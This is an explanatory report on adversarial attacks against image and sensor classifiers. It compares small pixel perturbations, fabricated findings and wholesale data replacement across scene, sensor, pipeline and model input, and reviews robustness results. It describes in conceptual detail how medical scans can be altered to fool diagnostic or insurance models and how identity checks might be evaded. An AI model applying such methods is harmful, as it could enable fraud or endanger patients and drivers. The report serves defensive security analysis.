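# Threat models for attacks on image and sensor systems: small pixel changes versus replaced sensor data

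## What is a threat model, and where can an attacker act?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, stop sign or speed-limit sign, the holder of this passport or somebody else. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers collect labelled examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels, rather than writing rules to tell the categories apart. Similar models draw boxes around objects in a picture, or read signals such as a heart trace or a series of glucose measurements. Hospitals, carmakers and banks rely on these models, and some people benefit when a model is wrong.

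Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace much of the modern research on deliberately caused errors to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to cause them. One group, led by Christian Szegedy, altered images so slightly that a person saw no difference, yet a neural network classified them differently. The group called these images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* is also the field's standard list of terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition in March 2025 as AI 100-2.

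People use "adversarial example" in a wide and a narrow sense. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the wide sense, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The NIST glossary defines it more narrowly as "a modified testing sample", which implies that the attacker altered a genuine image and leaves it unclear whether an image made from scratch qualifies. The wide sense is more useful for security because a hospital that acts on a wrong answer suffers the same harm whether the attacker altered an image or made one from scratch.

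A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that the attacker may be a patient who wants a false all-clear to escape the stigma of a disease, or a false alarm to move up the waiting list for surgery. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

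In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Black-box attacks can still be practical. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the real one.

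Researchers are most often vague about the remaining two parts, access and permitted change. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. A developer's claim that a model withstands attack is not very informative unless it also describes the attacker.

NIST sorts attacks by whether they break a system's availability, integrity or privacy. This report covers integrity attacks on the inputs of a model already in use, which NIST calls evasion. It does not cover poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself during training. For evasion, NIST lists a capability called testing data control, meaning that the attacker can alter the samples a deployed model receives. This covers both a sticker on a lens and a rewritten file on a hospital server. *Robust Vision Systems for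 Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a similarly broad category, grouping evasion and the interception of data in transit under a single "input" surface. Seeing the differences between these attacks requires following an image along its route.

### One chest X-ray, from exposure to report

The exposure starts in an X-ray tube, where fast electrons strike a metal target and give off radiation. The beam weakens as it crosses the patient's chest. *Recent Development in X-Ray Imaging Technology* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the law as I = I₀e^(−μd), where I₀ is the intensity going in, I is the intensity coming out, d is the thickness of the material and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which is high for bone and low for air-filled lung. The resulting pattern of shadows is all the information about the chest that the later stages receive. The patient and surroundings make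 up the scene, which is the first access point. For example, a patient can replace the entire picture without touching a computer by sending somebody else to be X-rayed.

The second access point is the sensor, which consists of a flat detector behind the patient and its electronics. *Diagnostic imaging costs before and after digital tomosynthesis implementation in patient management* describes a General Electric machine whose detector is 41 centimetres square, with pixels 200 micrometres across, or roughly 2,050 pixels to a side. A layer of caesium iodide turns the X-rays into light, silicon photodiodes turn the light into an electrical signal, and the electronics convert the signal at each pixel into one of 16,384 grey levels.

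Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, explain why a threat model should treat the sensor as a separate point of attack. Cryptography can protect a measurement once it is in digital form, but nothing can authenticate the measurement itself. Signal injection means making a sensor report false values by sending it physical energy. For example, an attacker can use radio waves to alter what a microphone records without changing the sound in the room. The paper distinguishes this from changing the scene, as when someone holds a flame to a temperature sensor and the sensor correctly reports the higher temperature.

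The image travels from the detector to the hospital's PACS, the system that stores and distributes images, as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Software called an adapter fetched every image from the PACS, read the labels for machine type and body part in each file, and passed on only chest X-rays. Because staff do not always fill in these labels correctly, a small neural network then checked that the image showed a chest in the standard back-to-front view. Software normally also rescales an image to the dimensions the main model expects.

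The third access point is the data pipeline, which is everything that carries, stores or prepares data between the sensor and the model. It usually includes several places where an attacker could act. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) treat every component of an AI medical device as a place where false data might enter. They found 36 publicly known software flaws that an attacker might use to insert false data into five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. This is not a full count, because they checked only the ten newest records for each technology. They also judged the flaws from written descriptions and did not demonstrate the attacks.

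The fourth access point is the model's input, the finished array of numbers that the network receives. At Phu Tho, the main classifier turned that array into a probability that the chest was abnormal. If the probability exceeded 0.5, another model drew boxes around the suspected lesions. The last step is the radiologist. Some departments write their reports on structured templates that follow an international profile, IHE-MRRT, and software can enter the model's findings directly into them. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* describes such a setup, in which a commercial chest X-ray tool supplies the finding, its position in the lung and a rough probability.

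The radiologist and the model do not always receive the same copy of a scan. At Phu Tho, the adapter read from the PACS, so both used the same stored file. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a different setup at the University of California, San Francisco, where a router sends each scan separately to the PACS and to the server that runs the AI. An attacker who acts before the router deceives both the radiologist and the model. An attacker who acts on the AI branch deceives only the model, and the radiologist can still compare its answer with the genuine image.

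A wrong answer alone is not evidence of an attack. The Phu Tho system missed 31.4% of the examinations that radiologists had reported as abnormal, with no known attacker involved.

### Where the attacker gets in, and how much may change

An access point defines where an attacker acts, but not how much the attacker may change there. Three kinds of change matter most. A small perturbation stays within a mathematically defined size limit so that the image's true label remains the same. A fabricated finding is a realistic local change to otherwise genuine data, such as an added or erased tumour. Wholesale replacement substitutes a complete image, recording or signal for the real one.

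Gilmer and colleagues divide the possibilities more finely, into five cases grouped by where the attacker's starting image comes from. In two, the attacker receives a genuine image and must preserve its content, with changes that must be undetectable in one case and may be visible in the other. In the remaining three, the attacker may supply any input at all, any input that looks real, or any input with the required content. A fabricated tumour fits neither group neatly, because the attacker starts from a particular patient's scan but aims to change its content.

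Crossing the four access points with the three kinds of change gives twelve combinations.

| Access point | Small perturbation | Fabricated finding | Wholesale replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Odd: stickers on a road sign keep its meaning but are plainly visible | A wig worn for a face check | Another person's photograph held up to the camera |
| Sensor | A translucent dotted sticker on the lens | Projected light that makes a stop sign appear | Nearly empty for cameras; a chosen waveform forced on a simpler sensor |
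| Data pipeline | A perturbation added to camera data before the operating system processes them | A disease added to a chest X-ray | An invented video fed in behind the image sensor |
| Model's input | Faint noise computed from the classifier's parameters | Odd: a disease added only to the model's copy | Odd: any picture a user uploads to a cloud classifier |

Faint changes work poorly when made in the physical scene. Vassilev and colleagues note that a physical attack has to survive different distances, angles and lighting, as well as the limits of the camera, so attackers tend to use patterns that anyone can see. One example is an adversarial patch, which is optimised to mislead a model across many different images. It fits none of the three columns well because it is neither small nor believable as evidence. The metal objects in *X-Adv* (2023) also fit poorly. Researchers 3D-printed them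 in computed shapes, placed them around prohibited items in baggage, and misled a commercial X-ray security system. They used metal because an X-ray image depends on material and thickness, so a printed pattern that confuses an ordinary camera has little effect on it.

The wig comes from a fraud case in the NIST taxonomy, in which a man got fake driving licences past a face-recognition service. Specialists in identity checks distinguish presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to the camera, from injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds fake data into the system.

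*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a small perturbation at the sensor, where a pattern of dots on the lens makes a classifier err while the object in view stays untouched. The same dots affect every picture, so one pattern had to work across many angles and scales. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) points out that a doctored lens affects one car wherever it goes, unlike a doctored road sign, which affects every car that passes it.

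In *GhostImage* (2020), researchers made a stop sign appear in a camera's image by shining a projector at the camera. The optics prevent a projector from sending a picture straight into the camera, so they exploited lens flare and automatic exposure. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen would leave this attack out of their survey, because a camera is meant to measure visible light. It still belongs with the sensor in the table, because the false sign exists only in the camera's optics. Their survey does include attacks that impose a precise waveform the attacker chooses. Such an attack replaces all the data from a sensor with a single output, but a camera frame consists of millions of values.

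An attacker can act at several points in the data pipeline. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists an attack called HitM that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Chang and colleagues describe Jekyll, a method that alters a patient's chest X-ray so that a reader would diagnose a disease of the attacker's choice. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes how hardware between a device's image sensor and its processor can supply a wholly fabricated video, which the device accepts as its own camera's output.

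Research on attacks at the model's input usually studies small perturbations. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, tested several standard methods of this kind and a new one that redraws the X-ray with an image generator. The redrawn images show how the first two columns can overlap. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of them when the task concerned a single disease, but for only 73.8% when it covered many. Where the interpretation changed, the attack had arguably begun to fabricate findings.

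The other two cells in that row are odd. A tumour added only to the model's copy of the scan may still mislead the model, but the radiologist's copy does not show it. A member of the public who uploads an arbitrary picture to a cloud classifier has replaced nothing, because the service lets every user choose the input.

Someone who can write to stored pixels can usually make all three kinds of change, because a person free to write any image can also write one nearly identical to the original. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), researchers with access to a single point on the link between a vehicle's camera and its driver-assistance system could insert a complete false frame, a horizontal stripe, or just a traffic sign.

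There are exceptions. Later compression or rescaling can remove a faint perturbation but leave a fake tumour visible. An attacker who can write data but not read it has no original image to perturb, and can only substitute an image prepared beforehand.

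## What does the small-perturbation threat model assume?

Most research on attacks at the model's input starts from one optimisation problem. The attacker holds an image x whose true label is y, and looks for the change d that makes the model as wrong as possible while staying below a size limit:

maximise L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The image x is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture or three per pixel for a colour one. The attacker adds the change d, a list of the same length, to x number by number. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For most classifiers, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label, so it is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. In a targeted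 attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the answer they want the model to give.

The most common choice is the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Some papers use ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, or ℓ0, the number of pixels changed. A model may resist attacks under one norm and fail under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten published robust models under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and reports that testing under several norms reveals failures that testing under only one misses.

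### Why tiny changes add up

For example, a model might take a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all), with brightness running from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a disease if the total is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about 5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

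The best attack raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, and 50,176 of them add about 10. If the attacker picks the directions at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.0002 × √50,176, or about 0.045. The best attack therefore shifts the score 224 times as much as a typical random change, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. That ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with resolution.

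*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) applied this reasoning to neural networks, on the hypothesis that they behave almost linearly around a given image. Its fast gradient sign method uses the network's gradient in place of a linear model's per-pixel weights. The gradient gives the slope for each pixel, which is how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method changes every pixel by ε in one step, brightening those with positive slopes and darkening those with negative slopes.

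The linear sum explains why tiny changes can matter, but it describes real networks poorly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the path from an image to its attacked version than along a random direction. Older attack results fit this. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the one-step method caused error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for limits between 2 and 32 grey levels. A limit sixteen times larger would shift a linear score sixteen times as far, but here it hardly changed the error rate. A single long step probably overshoots the region where the slopes predict the score well.

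### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the slopes after each. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD, because it amounts to descending on the negative of the loss. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed image.
3. Move every pixel a fixed short distance up or down, according to the sign of its slope.
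4. Project the result back inside the limit. Under the maximum norm, this means trimming any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps run the whole procedure again from other random starts.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their models using ten steps of 2 grey levels each, with every pixel kept within 8 levels of its original value. A pixel originally at 120 with a random start at 123 might climb to 125, 127 and then 129, where the projection returns it to 128. The result must also be a valid image (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), so a pixel that began at 252 cannot exceed 255.

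The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, and PGD is not guaranteed to reach the highest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that a few much higher peaks might exist.

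The same paper used the attack in a defence called adversarial training. At each training step, the developer attacks the training images, then adjusts the model to classify the altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each step takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

### What the problem takes for granted

The formula begins with x, an image that the attacker did not choose, so the threat model excludes a patient who can pick which of several scans to submit. The attacker must also be able to read x before altering it, since the slopes depend on the image.

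Researchers also keep the label y fixed, assuming without checking each image that any change smaller than ε leaves the true answer the same. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption in a small study with human volunteers on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories. With a limit of 8 grey levels, they estimated that the original label no longer suited about 10% of the attacked images, including one that people no longer agreed showed a horse.

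A change's size under a norm can also be a poor guide to whether it affects the image's meaning. In the 224-by-224 example, faint grain of 0.02 on every pixel has a Euclidean size of 4.48, while a bright spot ten pixels square, raised by 0.2, has a size of 2.0. Any Euclidean limit that allows the grain therefore also allows the spot, even though on a lung scan the spot might look like a nodule and the grain like nothing. A maximum-norm limit would exclude this spot, but it would also exclude shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which normally changes no diagnosis.

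The limit on how much each pixel can change is a convention, usually 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norms used to set such limits as stand-ins for human perception, based on the belief that the attacker has to avoid being noticed. Real attackers may not accept that restriction.

Writing the attack as x + d also assumes that the attacker has write access to the exact digital input after capture, and that no lens blur, compression or later rescaling affects the change. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning products with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make such fine changes to a model's input, and are not limited to fine changes either.

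The threat model also assumes that the defender fixes the model before the attacker responds to it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who sees the attack method first has a large advantage, because they can collect its outputs and train on them. That advantage disappears if the attacker can recompute the changes for each new model.

### Attacking without the model's parameters

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, but a black-box attacker can instead run PGD on a substitute model, an approach called a transfer attack. The linear example suggests why the resulting change can also mislead the real model, even if the two models differ considerably. If the substitute's weights match the sign of the real ones at only 60% of the pixels, the change pushes the right way at those pixels and the wrong way at the other 40%, for a net shift of about 2. That is a fifth of the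 full effect, but still 45 times the typical effect of changing the pixels in random directions.

Transfer attacks usually succeed less often than attacks that use the target model's gradients. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% when the attacker had its gradients.

The attacker can instead query the real model repeatedly. If the model returns a score, the attacker can change one pixel slightly and see how the score changes, which gives the slope for that pixel. A single gradient over all 50,176 pixels would take about 50,000 queries. Practical methods avoid most of these queries by changing many pixels at once in random patterns, or by using a substitute model to guide the direction of the change. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it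 gradually towards the genuine image, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

Defenders can detect an attacker's queries. Evtimov and colleagues found that their own attacks rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even though they knew the software and the model thoroughly. They recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. A black-box threat model should therefore specify how many attempts the attacker gets and whether anyone is monitoring them.

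### How an adversarial patch differs

With an adversarial patch, the change doesn't have to be small, and the attacker doesn't have to edit each image. The attacker chooses a region and may fill it with any colours. They still follow the gradient, but they average the loss over many pictures and over many positions, sizes and rotations of the patch, so that each step improves the pattern for the whole collection. They no longer project the change to within ε, and only have to keep the colours valid or printable. They can then print the finished pattern and place it in a scene they have never photographed.

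In the linear example, if the picture is mid-grey, a patch pixel can move by 0.5, to black or white, which is 25 times the earlier limit of 0.02. A 45 by 45 pixel patch, or 4% of the picture, then shifts the score by about 10, as much as the faint change to the whole image. The patch contributes the same amount to a linear score whatever the rest of the picture contains. In a neural network, its effect can depend on the rest of the picture, so the attacker has to average over many images.

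Patches also have drawbacks for attackers. Evtimov and colleagues judged that making one takes considerable expertise and knowledge of the model's internals. In their video tests, physical adversarial objects worked in some frames and failed in others, and the researchers suggest treating this inconsistency as a warning sign of an attack.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models listed there. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% with a limit of 8 grey levels, compared with 46% for Mądry and colleagues' model in 2017. The best ImageNet model reached 62.12% with a limit of 4. The newest model on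 the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these records were about two years old by July 2026.

Robust models also make more mistakes than ordinary models on unaltered images, so a hospital or carmaker that used one would lose accuracy even when nobody was attacking it. On CIFAR-10, the record holder for robustness classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

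More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million synthetic images. From the trend across their models, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with the training methods of 2024, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They estimated that humans would also score near 90% on the same attacked images, because some of those images no longer match their labels.

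These scores also depend on the attacks used, since a stronger attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. A certified defence instead provides a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. Such a proof is easy for the linear score. The absolute weights sum to about 502, so a change of at most ε per pixel shifts the score by at most 502ε. An image that scores 5 is therefore safe up to an ε of about 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels.

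Deep networks are much harder to certify. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that exact certification is NP-complete for common networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. One workaround is to track a range of possible values through every layer and check that the correct class always scores highest at the output. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so developers have to train the network to keep them narrow.

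Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured how training for certification affects accuracy in a single seven-layer design, using CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8 grey levels. With adversarial training alone, the network classified 73.55% of ordinary images correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. With training for certification, 35.84% of images could be proved safe, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 53.69%. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, likewise concludes that the best certified models still offer a worse trade-off than adversarially trained ones.

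Another approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. If a network's output never moves a greater Euclidean distance than its input, then the top class's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2, is a safe radius. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of 0.07, while a network with limited slopes had a guaranteed radius of 0.24. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this design to models with one to two billion parameters and improved on earlier results of the same type.

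| Images | Largest change | Evidence | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8 grey levels | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8 grey levels | Proof | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2 grey levels | Proof | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 95.5% | 87.3% | Bunzel |
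| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Proof | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | Proof | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4 grey levels | AutoAttack | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | Proof | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |

The Euclidean limits are smaller than they may appear. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of size 0.14 alters each colour value by about two thirds of a grey level, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A change of size 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, alters each value by about the same amount. The proofs in the table hold with certainty. Another method, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the image. It requires running the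 model many times, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

A certificate establishes only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently mistaken about an image gets a certificate for its mistake. The software that issues certificates can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited errors in one such program to obtain certificates for 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although many of the images had adversarial examples within the certified distance.

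## Why would an attacker who can write pixels keep the change small?

A certificate covers only an attacker who keeps the change within its limit, and an attacker who can write any pixels needs a reason to stay within it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for that reason in 2018. They found well over fifty papers on defences that all assumed a small perturbation of a random image, and asked who would attack a real product that way.

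### The 2018 critique

Gilmer and colleagues describe five "action spaces", which differ in what the attacker may submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image, and nobody may be able to tell the altered version from the original. The usual example is a road sign with changes so slight that only a car's software misreads it.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may alter it visibly as long as its content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping or a thick border.
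- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person. A group banned from a building might try to get any one member past a face-recognition camera while guards watch for odd behaviour.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a required message. A spammer's image has to show the advertisement, but the spammer can draw it from scratch.
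- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition has no human observer to worry about.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives convincing real cases for every action space except indistinguishable perturbation, in which the attacker's change must be imperceptible. An attack that is hard to notice is often easier to deny or can continue for longer. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one or start from another image.

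Gilmer and colleagues responded to the road-sign example with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. A subtle alteration takes expertise to design and may not work on a particular car's software or from another angle. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, at any distance and against any model. Wind also knocks signs over, so carmakers have to build vehicles that cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, at a face check with a guard present, a good prosthetic disguise fools both the guard and the software, while specially patterned glasses fool only the software.

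They also proposed a simple check on the standard rules, called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits a random unaltered image and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Every defence in their survey was vulnerable, because none classified all unaltered images correctly, and many raised the ordinary error rate. On the 2026 leaderboard, the most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Someone submitting random images would need about 16 attempts on average against the robust model and 200 against the ordinary one. On ImageNet, the averages are about 5 for the robust model and 11 for the ordinary one. Medical models can be even easier to fool this way. A patient with an abnormal chest X-ray who wanted a false all-clear from the Phu Tho system would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of getting it without altering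 the image.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the most robust classifier of handwritten digits then available, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit. In one attack, they left each digit and everything within two pixels of it alone, but let the rest of the image change freely. A person could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another, the "lines" attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and repeated this until the model made a mistake. This attack used no knowledge of the model or its training data, and needed a median of 6 queries.

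Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail because Mądry and colleagues had trained it against a different kind of change. Raising ε would not have solved the problem. The altered images were so far from the originals that any ε large enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits, so the images within the limit would no longer all have had the same correct label. Digits are an easy case for the attacker because most of the picture is empty, but the same problem arises wherever a large change can leave the meaning intact.

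Evtimov and colleagues similarly note that when a cloud service lets customers send pixels directly, an attacker can simply replace the image with one that does not match the scene. They suggest judging each attack by weighing what the attacker could gain against the resources it requires.

### Replies from Goodfellow and from ad-blocking

Ian Goodfellow, one of the critique's five authors, disagreed with part of it in a separate subsection. His coauthors had argued that a model should be easier to attack if it errs on a larger share of the inputs available to the attacker. Goodfellow answered that this share is usually irrelevant in security, where it matters more whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and reuse it against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each image. Those versions are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet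 most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability. For an attacker who needs one particular image misread, this method is much more useful than a 0.5% chance of a random error.

Goodfellow also argued that a developer should estimate how often attackers will appear, rather than assume that they always or never do. A graph in the paper shows that one defended model was worth using only if attackers who followed the specified rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation works for the 2026 leaderboard if an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally harmful. The robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images and 75.3 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it is the better choice once attacks make up more than 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.3), or 7.3%, of inputs. For ImageNet, the threshold is 16.4%. Few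 hospitals are likely to face attacks on one image in fourteen, but a successful fraud may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold.

Goodfellow also argued that research on small perturbations is useful basic science, whether or not it describes a real attacker. According to the critique, small perturbations were meant as an easily scored toy problem in the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow co-wrote. The hope was that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best ones seemed not to.

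A few months after the critique, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) called the small-change threat model "entirely appropriate" for a real case, ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. Because the software runs in the user's browser, an ad network can download it and study the model. The network has particular advertisements to show, so it can't keep drawing new ones until the blocker misses one, which rules out the test set attack. It also doesn't want the user to notice any change. The paper's attacks misled all seven visual detectors tested, with a success rate of 100%. In one demonstration, a doctored picture posted by one Facebook user made an ad-blocker hide another user's post.

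An ad network has good reason to keep the change small if it can, because it handles thousands of advertisements that belong to other companies, and those companies would probably object to visible patterns on them. The change arguably doesn't need to be strictly invisible, since an advertisement with a strange border would still work as an advertisement.

### Whose scan is it?

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, explained why an attacker might start from the patient's own medical image. A clinic that wants an insurer's model to confirm a disease the patient doesn't have could simply submit a genuine scan of someone who has it. But X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare the new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past submissions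 for the same body under another name, and either check would make repeated swaps risky. A small perturbation would pass both checks because it leaves the identifying features alone.

Later research supports the claim that scans identify their owners. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. It correctly classified 98.2% of pairs from different people and 92.9% of pairs from the same person. As a fraud check at that setting, it would miss 1.8% of swapped images and wrongly flag 7.1% of genuine ones. A closely related version still matched 86% of genuine pairs taken twelve years apart, and new disease in the later image made almost no difference.

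Matching can be more accurate with retinal photographs. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system set to raise a false alert on five of every 1,000 correctly labelled images. Of every 1,000 wrong assignments, it missed 0.4 in the Rotterdam Study (a Dutch population study), 1.1 in a US study of eye disease, and 9.3 in the UK Biobank, where it usually had only one other image of the eye to compare. It also found real mislabelled images in all three collections. The American Academy of Ophthalmology is more cautious. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports that the Academy advises against treating retinal images as biometric identifiers in research, because their quality varies and the retina changes with age, disease and treatment. The Rotterdam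 result weakens that objection, since the collection covers several types of camera and more than 30 years.

Hospitals and insurers may not run such checks. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, wrote that methods of this kind had not entered clinical use. They cite an average misfiling rate of 0.075% for radiography at one hospital. At that rate, 100,000 images would include 75 misfiled ones, while a system that raised five false alerts per 1,000 images would produce about 500. Staff would have to review nearly seven false alerts for each real error, and probably more for each fraud, if fraud is rarer than misfiling.

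The published tests also simulate clerical mistakes. Vargas Quiros and colleagues swapped in an image of a different patient with the same side, camera type and region of the eye. A fraudster with access to a large collection could search for the closest match instead, and would probably be caught less often. If a patient has no earlier scans, the insurer has nothing to compare the new image with, unless the substituted image is already on file under another name.

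The identity argument explains why an attacker would keep the patient's own scan, but not why they would keep the change small. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that adds a chosen disease to an existing chest X-ray in under two seconds on a consumer graphics card. Two radiology readers judged 93% of the results realistic, though the test included no genuine X-rays for comparison. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. By a general measure of image similarity, the edited X-rays were closer to the patient's original than different people's X-rays were to each other. Cooke and colleagues did not test the edited X-rays on a patient-matching system, but one that copes well with new disease, as Packhäuser and colleagues' did, would probably accept many of them.

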